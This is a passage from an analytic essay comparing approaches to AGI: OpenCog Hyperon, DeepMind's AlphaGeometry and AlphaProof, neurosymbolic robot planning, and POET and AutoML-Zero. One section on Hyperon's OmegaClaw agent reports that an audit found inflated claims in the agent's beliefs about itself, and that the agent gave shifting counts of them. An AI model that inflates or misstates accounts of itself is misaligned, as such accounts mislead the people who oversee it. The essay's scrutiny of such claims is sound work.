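4. MOSES takes over and breeds programs that choose the angle and force of the grip. It scores them on past attempts, but the robot has handled only a dozen damp boxes. Hundreds of programs score equally well, and now MOSES is stuck.
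5. PLN infers that damp cardboard behaves like thin cardboard. MOSES can therefore also score its programs on several hundred attempts with thin boxes, and one program comes out ahead.
6. The robot tries that program on the box. AtomSpace stores the program and the outcome, and PLN can use both when the next damp box arrives.

The handover in step 5 depends on the shared memory, because PLN has to detect that MOSES is short of examples, and MOSES has to be able to use PLN's conclusion as a reason to count other examples. If that conclusion is wrong, MOSES will evolve programs for the wrong material, so the link can also spread one component's mistakes to another.

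### The record from Webmind to OmegaClaw

Almost everything known about how well these systems perform comes from the people who built them. Webmind, in the late 1990s, was meant to run large numbers of pattern-recognising agents across the internet, but the hardware of the time was inadequate. Its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, introduced AtomSpace. Goertzel credits Novamente with limited practical uses, mostly in language processing and signal analysis. In 2008 the team released large parts of it as open-source software called OpenCog, accompanied by CogPrime, a theory of how the components should fit together to make a mind.

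Also in 2008, Goertzel, Iklé and their co-authors wrote that the practical application of PLN was "still at an early stage". They wanted it to handle inferences with billions of premises. By about 2020, OpenCog had proved hard to scale and use, and its developers decided to rebuild it almost from scratch as Hyperon. Goertzel recalls that the original OpenCog ran considerably slower than neural network software, which made the connection to Torch inefficient. This is a problem for the synergy argument, because the shared memory was supposed to make such exchanges efficient.

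Early demonstrations of Hyperon showed more about what MeTTa could express than about what the system could do. At a workshop in 2022, for example, Jonathan Warrell presented a very concise version of a set theory in which sets can contain themselves. At the AGI conference in Reykjavik in August 2025, Goertzel's *OpenCog Hyperon* (2025) presented the system as a "practical path" to AGI. The conference is not independent of the project. Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, introduces Goertzel as the head of the AGI Society, which runs the conference, and the society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026) lists a Hyperon Prize among the awards.

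The project's main new development in 2026 is OmegaClaw, software for building agents that run continuously. An ordinary language model handles the conversation, and a Hyperon layer provides long-term memory and some symbolic reasoning. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes discussing a mathematical paper on honesty, which he had written with the help of language models, with the first such agent, Max Botnick. The agent pointed out a gap in the argument, because a system can't correct a dishonest belief it has no way to detect. It cited an earlier audit in which a colleague had found inflated claims among the agent's beliefs about itself. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem.

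The objection was good, but the anecdote is weak evidence for Hyperon. The agent first put the number of inflated beliefs at five out of seven and later at two out of seven. Goertzel claims in his subtitle that the agent reprogrammed itself, but in its last message on the subject the agent reported that the new auditing code was not yet running in its main loop. Above all, nobody gave the same paper to the same language model without the Hyperon layer, and language models can find gaps in mathematical arguments without it. Goertzel himself calls the layer "thin" and says that the agent is far from human-level AGI.

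Hyperon's developers do not appear to have published a score on any test that other approaches also take. The October 2026 *Results* from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs abstract puzzle tests for AI, list scores for companies including Anthropic, Google and Meta, but none for Hyperon. The team doesn't yet have its own test battery either, according to Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, a post from the week after the July 2026 AGI conference. He distrusts ordinary benchmarks and instead proposes ten test environments, including a maze, a robot garden and a virtual science laboratory, with hidden problems and specialised programs for comparison.

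### Is combining the parts the hardest step?

Jeff Clune criticizes projects of this kind because their parts interact in complicated ways, which may make combining them the hardest step. Goertzel accepts much of this. He writes that adjusting dozens of components at once, after "blindly" mashing them together, becomes intractable. He therefore wants to add one component at a time, tune it, and keep it only if the system improves.

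Goertzel could still defend the project in two ways. He could argue that it has been short of money, though he mentions this in *OpenCog Hyperon* only as a joke, saying Hyperon would be far better funded if he had thought of inventing Bitcoin. He could also argue that the parts work well only in combination. He imagines twenty mechanisms that together perform far better than any nineteen of them.

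Goertzel's own proposal includes a way to measure synergy, which is to test components both singly and together. With two components, X and Y, there are four versions to compare. The scores below are invented:

| Version | Parts help each other | Parts interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Neither X nor Y | 40 | 40 |
| X only | 46 | 46 |
| Y only | 44 | 44 |
| X and Y | 62 | 43 |

X alone adds 6 points and Y alone adds 4, so the full system would score 50 if they didn't interact. A score of 62 would mean 12 points of synergy, and 43 would mean 7 points of interference. Testing every combination of three components requires eight versions, which is manageable. Twenty components would require 2²⁰, or just over a million, so Goertzel's team could measure only a small sample of the possible interactions.

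If the team finds interference, it would also have to record how much tuning each new component needs to learn whether money could remove the problem. If each takes about a month, however many are already in place, twenty components take twenty months, and a shortage of money would be a good explanation for slow progress. If each new component instead needs a month of adjustment for every component already there, the twentieth alone takes 19 months and the whole set takes 190, or nearly 16 years. Tuning time that rises like this would support Clune. More staff might not help much, since larger teams at Cycorp produced less.

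Goertzel now plans to give most of the implementation and testing to groups of AI agents, with people answering questions when the agents get stuck. This should make the work much cheaper, which would make it easier to test whether lack of money explains the project's slow progress. If labour becomes cheap and integration still stalls, money was probably not the main obstacle.

Goertzel expects any worthwhile component to improve many measurements as soon as it is added, even if it harms a few and the largest gains come later. So he doesn't use the argument that the parts help only together to excuse every failure before the system is complete. If several components in a row improved nothing, even after careful tuning and being added in more than one order, that would count against his theory. He also concedes that the mechanisms "might fail to synergize".

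Every version in such a comparison would have to use the same language model and the same amount of computation. Otherwise, a gain from a better language model could be mistaken for synergy.

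## AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof: neural networks joined to symbolic checkers

The hybrids with the best published results are much simpler than Hyperon. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof each prove theorems by pairing a neural network with a symbolic system. The network proposes a step that might help, and the symbolic system works out what follows from it or checks whether it is valid. A bad proposal wastes computing time but can't make a false theorem pass, as long as the symbolic system has no errors.

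DeepMind tested both on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

### One problem through AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine has two parts. One applies geometric rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does this one". The other does algebra on angles, lengths and ratios. For example, given a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it concludes that b = d, since both equal half of a + c. The engine alternates between the two parts until neither produces anything new, which usually takes seconds.

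The engine can deduce facts only about points already in the diagram. Many olympiad proofs depend on adding a point, and there are infinitely many to choose from. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained a language model to suggest points to add. Their simplest example is proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC.

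1. The engine deduces everything it can from AB = AC. The conclusion is not among the results, so the engine is stuck.
2. The language model reads the problem and adds one line: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again and compares triangles ABD and ACD. AB = AC by assumption, BD = DC because D is the midpoint, and the triangles share the side AD. All three sides match, so the angles at B and C match too.
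4. B, D and C lie on one line, so these are also the angles of the original triangle, and the proof is complete.

Harder problems need more rounds. One problem from the 2015 olympiad took three added points. The system can consider 512 alternative sets of additions at once and extend them for up to 16 rounds.

The language model is small, with 151 million parameters (adjustable weights), and its training data contained no human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. Some proofs used points that the conclusion didn't mention. For example, a proof that line HA is perpendicular to BC might also use points D and E. The program moved such points from the problem into the proof, where they served as examples of added points. This method produced 100 million distinct theorems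 with proofs, about 9 million of which included added points.

### How much the network contributed

The main test was a set of 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 onwards. AlphaGeometry's specialised language can express these problems, which make up about three-quarters of the eligible ones.

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
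| Full engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Full engine, with hand-written advice on adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry (full engine and trained network) | 25 |

GPT-4 solved none of the problems when it had to write whole proofs by itself. The engine alone solved 14. Adding the trained network let it solve 11 more, while adding the hand-written advice instead let it solve only four more, so the network had apparently learned something about adding points that people had not written down.

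Later experiments weakened that conclusion. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined Wu's method, an algebraic procedure from the 1970s that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved ten problems. Sinha and colleagues used it to build a fully symbolic system that solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry.

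Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, replacing the network with random choice. Their program added points at random, ran a symbolic engine, and tried again with different points up to 4,096 times. It solved 25 problems, and 28 when they favoured points with a special property, such as lying where three lines meet.

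Their engine was about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and could handle two definitions of the same point, so they changed more than the source of the suggestions. But without any added points, it solved 15 problems, only one more than AlphaGeometry's engine. Random points let it solve ten more, while the network's points let AlphaGeometry's engine solve 11 more. On a larger set of 409 problems, Duan and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry solved 43%, while their engine solved 50% with random points and 64% with the favoured points. They ran AlphaGeometry with a much narrower search than DeepMind had used, which probably lowered its score. Even so, the symbolic engine and the large number of attempts seem to have contributed more to AlphaGeometry's success than the original comparison suggested.

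Learned guidance may matter more on the hardest problems. TongGeometry, described in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), solved all 30 problems and relied on a learned estimate of progress for the two most difficult. One of those was the sixth problem from 2008, but Duan and colleagues print a proof of it that their program found without a neural network.

DeepMind's successor system also improved through changes to several parts at once. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that it solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. Some of the gain came from extending the hand-written language for stating problems, which raised its coverage from 66% to 88% of them. Among the problems the language could express, the success rate rose from 82%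 to 95%.

Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs is wrong. A step in its solution to a 2020 problem assumes that three points lie on a line without proving it. They suspect a programming mistake. A symbolic engine guarantees correct proofs only if people have programmed it correctly. The error lowers AlphaGeometry's score to 24.

### How AlphaProof learns from Lean

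AlphaProof relies on Lean, a language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs as code. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks every finished proof. A user normally builds a proof with *tactics*, short commands that change what remains to be proved. For example, to prove "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true", a user can apply one tactic to assume "P and Q" and another to split the goal into two smaller goals, Q and P, each of which follows from the assumption.

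*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats this process as a game. The position is Lean's current list of assumptions and goals, and a move is a tactic. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal, only the longest branch counts. Suppose a proof uses two tactics up to and including a split, and the resulting goals then take one and three more. Its score is −(2 + 3) = −5, although it contains six tactics. This scoring encourages AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

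AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It suggests tactics and estimates how much work remains, and a tree search uses these estimates to decide which lines of proof to explore. The design follows AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's self-play to other board games. Mathematics has no single starting position, though, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems. Its training had four steps:

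1. The network learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. A separate language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the network learned from the attempts that Lean confirmed.

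Mistranslations in the third step did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a statement that differed from the original problem. The fourth step used by far the most computation, equivalent to running one of Google's AI chips for about 80,000 days. AlphaProof's success on problems it had not trained on rose steadily during this step, so practice with Lean gave it abilities it had not gained through imitation.

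Lean made practice on this scale possible because no person had to grade the attempts. A Lean proof with a hundred steps is also as certain as one with two, whereas Cyc's arguments become less certain as they get longer.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before returning to the original. Hubert and colleagues tested it on past non-geometry IMO problems. It solved 33% with two minutes on one chip per problem, 44% with 12 hours, and 58% when it could also train on variants for the equivalent of 500 days on one chip.

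At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Hubert and colleagues write that earlier AI systems could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest IMO problems.

The systems had help and extra time. Experts translated the five problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a general language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones. Each of its three solutions took two to three days, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. AlphaProof solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. It was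 also weakest in combinatorics on past problems, solving 20%, compared with over 70% in algebra and number theory.

### Gold medals in ordinary prose

A year later, a language model did better without a symbolic checker. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The model worked without tools in two sessions of four and a half hours and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, which former IMO medallists graded. OpenAI ran the test itself and disclosed little about the model, but one of its researchers said it had received "very little IMO-specific work". Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal level, and in 2026 companies claimed perfect scores.

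The seven-point difference means little by itself, because the problems change every year. It matters more that a general model needed no expert to translate the problems and finished within the contestants' time limit. If OpenAI's account is accurate, a system can write proofs at this level without a separate symbolic component.

But people still had to read the proofs. Three former medallists can grade five olympiad solutions, but research mathematics takes longer to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 research manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

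About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI plans to add more. If each family has one main result, people must still check the proofs of more than 200 of them. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others. Nobody has independently verified the whole collection.

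In AlphaProof, Lean checked each step during the search, and the network learned from the results. In the 2026 release, Lean instead lets outsiders check finished arguments without trusting the model that wrote them.

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that this statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new. For example, a theorem might be about functions with a certain property, and the translation into Lean might define the property so strictly that no function has it. Lean would still accept a proof, because anything follows from an assumption that can never be true. Checking the statement and its novelty is usually much less work than checking a long proof line by line.

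### Towers of Hanoi with a robot arm

Supporters of hybrids also cite a Tufts University robot experiment reported in *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used a simulated robot arm and a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with blocks instead of discs. The goal is to move a stack from one place to another, one block at a time, without ever putting a larger block on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n blocks, which is seven for three blocks and 15 for four.

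They compared a hybrid with π0, a *vision-language-action model* (a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements). One version of π0 received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi". A second version received a correct plan, one step at a time. The hybrid used a symbolic planner to choose the moves and small neural networks to carry them out.

The table compares their results with a prediction, which is the success rate for a single move raised to the power of the number of moves in the shortest solution.

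| | Hybrid | π0 by itself | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three blocks, predicted | 93% | 38% | 3% |
| Three blocks, actual | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, predicted | 86% | 12% | below 0.1% |
| Four blocks, actual | 78% | 0% | 0% |

The main result, 95% against 34%, is close to what the single-move rates predict. A robot that drops or misses a block 13% of the time will often fail to make seven good moves in a row, however well it plans. Duggan and colleagues likewise attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements. Even the version with a correct plan, which had no planning to do, never finished the puzzle.

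The four-block result is better evidence for symbolic planning. None of the systems had trained on complete four-block games. With three blocks, the first block goes to the right-hand area, but with four it has to go to the middle. Both versions of π0 appeared to repeat the three-block routine, even when instructed to use the middle. The hybrid, whose planner computed a new sequence from the rules, solved 78% of the puzzles.

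The planner had several things that π0 lacked:

- People had labelled the links between high-level states in the demonstrations, such as which arrangement of blocks a move leads to.
- A separately trained detector converted the camera images into the positions of the blocks.
- The user supplied the start and the goal as symbols.
- The planning program already contained a general method of searching for a sequence of moves, which people had written.

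The hybrid inferred the rules of the puzzle from 50 demonstrations of single moves, whereas π0 trained on 300 longer demonstrations, some of them complete three-block solutions. The hybrid therefore learned more from less data, but its designers had already divided the scene into objects, positions and states. The comparison shows the value of the hybrid as a whole, including this design work, and can't isolate the value of symbolic planning. Duggan and colleagues also left on a default setting meant for movement data in a different format, though they report that turning it off did not change the overall pattern.

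Training the hybrid used 0.85 megajoules of energy, while adapting π0 to the task used 68.5, about 80 times as much. The π0 figure doesn't include the energy used in its original training.

A language model might supply the plans instead. Duggan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the puzzle's rules and pictures of the start and goal. Of its plans, 84% were the shortest possible and the other 16% were invalid. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans. For a puzzle with known rules, a classical planner uses far less computing power and is more dependable, but it requires someone to write the problem in a planning language first, which GPT-5 did not.

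*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) combines these abilities. A model that handles images and text looks for the facts relevant to a household task and writes them in a planning language, and a symbolic planner finds the actions. The system succeeded on 90% to 99.5% of tasks in two simulated environments. A small model with the planner was also more reliable than a much larger model without it. These results are stronger evidence for hybrids than the three-block result because they cover more varied tasks and separate the planner's benefit from that of a larger network. The planner still needed a formal description of what each action does.

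*Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict the results of a robot's actions and uses those predictions to plan. With a real robot arm and four discs, it completed 100% of the puzzle. Its training data still came from a symbolic planner, which generated random legal moves.

### When is a system a hybrid?

Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are good at recognising patterns but poor at planning and reliable reasoning, so AI systems should use classical methods to plan and reason. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he presents the Tufts study as support for a 2025 Apple paper, which found that language models could solve small Tower of Hanoi puzzles but failed as the number of discs grew. The Tufts results resemble Apple's only in that π0 failed to adapt to four blocks. Marcus writes that the robot models also worked well on small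 versions, but π0 failed two-thirds of the time on the smallest puzzle, mainly because of movement errors.

Marcus points out that the Tufts hybrid was built for one purpose, and says that a general system would have to work out for itself what each situation requires. He calls the hybrid approach a starting point and not a panacea.

Marcus also argued more broadly in 2025 that leading language models had "accidentally vindicated" hybrids because they increasingly relied on symbolic tools such as code interpreters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. For example, a language model asked to multiply two 20-digit numbers can write a one-line program. An interpreter, which is a conventional symbolic system, then runs the program and returns the exact answer. In Marcus's view, this combination is already a hybrid.

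Whether he is right depends on what counts as one. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted hybrids into six classes according to how their parts fit together:

| How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|
| A network takes in symbols, such as words, and produces symbols | Any language model |
| A symbolic procedure calls on a network | AlphaGo; AlphaProof's tree search |
| A network turns what it perceives into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them | The Tufts hybrid |
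| A symbolic system generates or labels a network's training data | AlphaGeometry's 100 million theorems |
| Rules determine how the network is built | Logic Tensor Networks, which build logical formulas into a network |
| A neural system has symbolic reasoning embedded in it | Closest match: a language model with a code interpreter |

A system can belong to several classes. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned from data that a symbolic engine generated, and it also uses that engine to solve problems.

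The definition in the top row includes every language model, because words are symbols. The OpenAI model that wrote its olympiad proofs in prose would therefore be a hybrid too. The claim that hybrids are the way to AGI would then be almost impossible to refute, since any success by a language model would count in its favour. It would also give builders no guidance on what to do differently.

The claim is specific enough to test when it names a symbolic component and predicts that the system will do worse without it. Marcus's example meets this standard for long multiplication, because researchers can remove the interpreter and count the errors. But OpenAI's model reached a gold-medal score on olympiad proofs without an interpreter, so the example does not carry over to them. Researchers can also remove the neural network instead. When Duan and colleagues did this to a geometry hybrid, its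 performance fell very little.

People wrote AlphaGeometry's symbolic rules, and Trinh and colleagues say that extending the method to another branch of mathematics would require a formal way of stating its problems, a generator of random premises, a symbolic engine and a way to trace each conclusion back to its premises. Each new subject would therefore need some of the manual work of the hand-specified route. With a code interpreter, people write one general programming language and the network writes each program, which is closer to the program synthesis that the AI researcher François Chollet favours. This avoids building an engine for every subject, but the interpreter runs the program without checking that it answers the question.

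## POET and AI-generating algorithms: evolving the problems along with the solvers

AlphaProof could practise on millions of statements because it started from roughly a million problems that people had already written. A program that invented its own problems would not need human-written ones. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Uber AI Labs published in 2019, does this on a small scale by evolving obstacle courses together with simulated robots that learn to walk across them. Jeff Clune, one of its designers, regards it as an early step towards an *AI-generating algorithm*, a program that would produce general intelligence with people designing as little of the result as possible.

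### The manual path and Clune's alternative

Clune (2019) thinks most researchers are on a "manual path" to AGI, looking for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assuming that someone will eventually put them together. His paper *AI-GAs* lists more than fifty candidate blocks, including attention, planning and curiosity, and calls the list very partial. He worries more about combining the blocks than finding them. A block may work well with some blocks and badly with others, and faults are hard to find in a machine with dozens of parts that nobody fully understands. The largest combinations he knew of had about six to thirteen blocks. A complete combination might take a dedicated team years, on the scale of the Apollo programme, but research culture rewards small teams that publish often.

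The work required is probably less than the list suggests, because several entries are alternative ways of doing the same job, such as giving a network a memory. Even with a shorter list, the components would still have to be put together, a problem Goertzel is trying to manage in Hyperon by adding one component at a time.

Clune has two reasons for thinking that a search could do this work instead. The first is the trend Sutton describes in *The Bitter Lesson*, in which learned components replace hand-designed ones. Clune expects learning to take over the design of networks and learning rules as well. The second is that natural evolution has already produced general intelligence, which makes this "the only approach that we are certain can work". But Clune accepts that engineers would need to imitate evolution with far less computation, and evolution's success does not show that such an imitation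 would work.

An AI-generating algorithm would have three "pillars":

- It would search for the architecture of the network, meaning its layers and connections.
- It would learn the learning algorithm. An outer program would train a network on many tasks and reward it for learning new ones quickly. Clune's group used this method to train a network that could learn 600 tasks in a row without overwriting what it had learned before.
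- It would generate the environments in which the network learns, and present them in a useful order. Clune considers this the hardest and least-studied pillar.

Such an algorithm would also be a seed. It need not be evolutionary, because gradient methods can also drive the outer program.

On balance, Clune expects AI-generating algorithms to reach general AI before the manual path does, but he has "high uncertainty" and thinks either could get there first. He also expects the manual path to produce better and more useful systems in the near to middle term. He asked researchers to shift their efforts to AI-generating algorithms mainly because so few were working on them.

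### How POET pairs courses with walkers

POET's walker is a two-legged figure in a two-dimensional world. A neural network with about 2,800 weights takes in 24 measurements, such as the distance to obstacles and the positions of the joints, and controls the hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

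Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, started with flat ground and a walker with random weights. POET then repeats these steps:

1. It copies courses whose walkers score at least 200 and changes the copies slightly, for example by making the stumps taller, the gaps wider or the ground rougher.
2. It tries existing walkers on the new courses. A score below 50 means that a course is too hard for now, and a score above 300 that it is too easy, so POET rejects both. It gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
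3. It trains each walker on its own course.
4. At intervals, it tests the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.
5. When there are more than 20 active courses, it retires the oldest.

The training in step 3 uses an *evolution strategy*. POET makes copies of a walker's network, adds random noise to all the weights, scores each copy, and shifts the original weights towards the noise that helped. The direction of the shift is

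g = (1 ÷ nσ) × (E₁ε₁ + E₂ε₂ + … + Eₙεₙ),

where n is the number of copies, Eᵢ is the score of copy i, εᵢ is its noise and σ sets the size of the noise. The one-weight network used earlier to explain gradient descent shows what this calculates. Its weight is 1, and it should turn an input of 2 into an output of 6. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the noise in two copies happens to be +1 and −1.

- The copies have weights of 1.1 and 0.9, and their outputs are 2.2 and 1.8.
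- If the score is minus the squared error, they score −14.44 and −17.64.
- The shift is g = (−14.44 + 17.64) ÷ (2 × 0.1) = 16.

Gradient descent gave the same number with the opposite sign, −16, because it measured error instead of score. With thousands of weights and truly random noise, an evolution strategy only roughly estimates the gradient, so POET averages over 512 copies. But the strategy needs only the scores, which is useful when no simple formula connects a weight to a fall.

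In one run, transfer between courses helped a walker find a better gait. The walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which worked well enough there. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it stumbled repeatedly before learning to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the upright walker back to the flat course. After further training it scored 349 there, while the crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

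### Courses that direct training did not solve

Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each with the same evolution strategy, making five attempts per course. POET's walkers had scored over 230 on all five courses.

| Course | Best score from direct training |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
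| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

The directly trained walkers learned to go forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle. The penalty for falling is 100 points and the penalty for standing still is almost nothing, so a walker that is beginning to learn to jump scores worse than one that stands still. POET's walkers could practise on easier courses before the gaps became so wide.

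A stronger comparison used a gradual curriculum, in which each walker started on flat ground and the obstacles grew in small steps towards those of the target course. This often worked for the least difficult targets but failed on the harder ones. When Wang and colleagues switched off transfers in POET, it solved no courses in the most difficult class. Both results suggest that POET benefited from training walkers on many courses at once.

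POET trained for more steps in total than the methods it was compared with. The curriculum got as many steps as POET had used on the target and its direct ancestors, but no extra steps to match those used on the rest of POET's population. A full POET run trains up to 20 walkers for 25,200 rounds, or about 500,000 steps, while direct training on the first three courses in the table stopped at 16,000. But POET's steps also went toward solving many other courses, and the direct runs had got stuck, so more steps might not have helped them.

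A more serious problem is that POET had already solved all the test courses, so the comparison could not include a course that direct training solves and POET never reaches. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) repeated the test in *Enhanced POET*, with budgets equivalent to what POET had used on each target, and added PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Direct training again did much worse on courses from the middle and end of the runs, but POET had already solved these too. The experiments are good evidence that a varied set of problems can teach skills that direct practice does not, but weak evidence that POET could reach a goal chosen in advance, which its designers say it cannot guarantee. Clune answers that general intelligence need not be the stated goal, because people would recognise it if it appeared.

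### Evolution from scratch, from Tierra to AutoML-Zero

Artificial life researchers had been trying for decades to start an open-ended process. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions, but he specified no fitness function beyond survival. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon evolved, which copied themselves using other programs' code, and then hosts evolved that resisted them. But new behaviors appeared less often over time, and Tierra's organisms never became much more than efficient copiers.

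In a 2003 experiment, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues gave Avida's digital organisms extra processing time for performing logic functions. The most complex function, which checks whether two inputs are equal bit by bit, evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler functions also earned rewards, and in none of 50 when they did not. POET's walkers needed easier courses in much the same way. But people had chosen Avida's nine rewarded functions, and an organism that could perform all nine would earn no further reward for evolving new ones.

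*Neuroevolution* applies evolutionary search to neural networks. NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, starts with minimal networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation, so it evolves the structure as well as the weights. It evolved networks that could balance two poles on a moving cart, without receiving any speeds as input, in about a fifth as many trials as the best earlier method. These networks were tiny, and even by the late 2010s researchers were evolving the weights of networks with at most a few million connections.

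Joel Lehman and Stanley then tried removing the goal. Their *novelty search* selects whatever behaves most differently from earlier candidates. They tested it on a maze where the direct route to the exit is a dead end. Rewarding robots for getting closer to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while rewarding them for ending up somewhere new solved it in 39. The researchers had chosen to compare robots by their final position, and a maze has few places to end up. In a larger space, most novelty may be useless. Clune doubts that novelty alone could reproduce the growth of complexity on Earth, because natural selection also rewards doing well within each niche.

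Evolved networks competed with human-designed ones in image classification. In 2017 a Google team led by Esteban Real started from trivial networks and evolved one that correctly classified 94.6% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. By 2019, according to Clune, architecture search had produced record results on both CIFAR and the much larger ImageNet. In these systems evolution determined each network's layout, but gradient descent still trained its weights.

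*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used evolution to search for the learning algorithm too. Each candidate had three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction, and learned from the correct answer. All three started empty. Mutations inserted, removed or changed instructions drawn from 65 mathematical operations, which included no derivatives or ready-made machine learning methods. In each cycle, the program picked ten candidates at random, copied and mutated the best of them, and deleted the oldest candidate in the population.

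The search discovered two-layer neural networks that learn by gradient descent. The first experiments made this easier by using data labelled by other neural networks and a smaller set of operations. With the full set and real images, evolution found algorithms that did better than a simple hand-designed network, using techniques such as averaging the weights over time. When data was scarce, it also found something like dropout, which makes networks less likely to memorise their examples. The search started from very little and reinvented several ideas that had taken researchers decades to develop, but it relied on small tasks, mostly telling two kinds of image apart.

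### Evolution or the search space?

In an evolved image classifier, people choose the parts that evolution can combine. Real and colleagues report that sophisticated search methods often do only slightly better than random choice in such search spaces, because people have filled the spaces with good solutions. In olympiad geometry, choosing points at random likewise did nearly as well as using a trained network. The records in image classification are therefore better evidence for automated search in general than for evolution.

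AutoML-Zero compares evolution with random search. In its search space, good algorithms for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10¹². At the search's top speed of 10,000 candidates per second on each processor core, a thousand cores would need about 28 hours to find one by chance. On harder tasks, evolution made enough progress and random search did not, so selection helped. People still supplied the training loop, the score and the algorithms' three-part structure.

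This pattern is discouraging for Clune's argument. Evolution reached the highest performance in spaces that people had carefully designed, but it mattered most in a much freer space, where the results were modest. More computation might change this, but so far these experiments don't show evolution both replacing human design and matching its best results.

### When a gradient is available

Random variation seems wasteful when a gradient can be calculated, and experience mostly supports this objection. An evolution strategy needed a large population to come close to ordinary gradient descent on an image network with three million weights. In another study, an evolutionary algorithm that adjusted about 9.5 million weights in a language network did worse than Adam, a common form of gradient descent.

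*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) complicates this picture with an experiment on much larger networks. The researchers used an evolution strategy to adjust all the weights in language models, up to eight billion per model, and compared the results with those of two standard forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. The models were tested on the Countdown task, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target, for example 950 = 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

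| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
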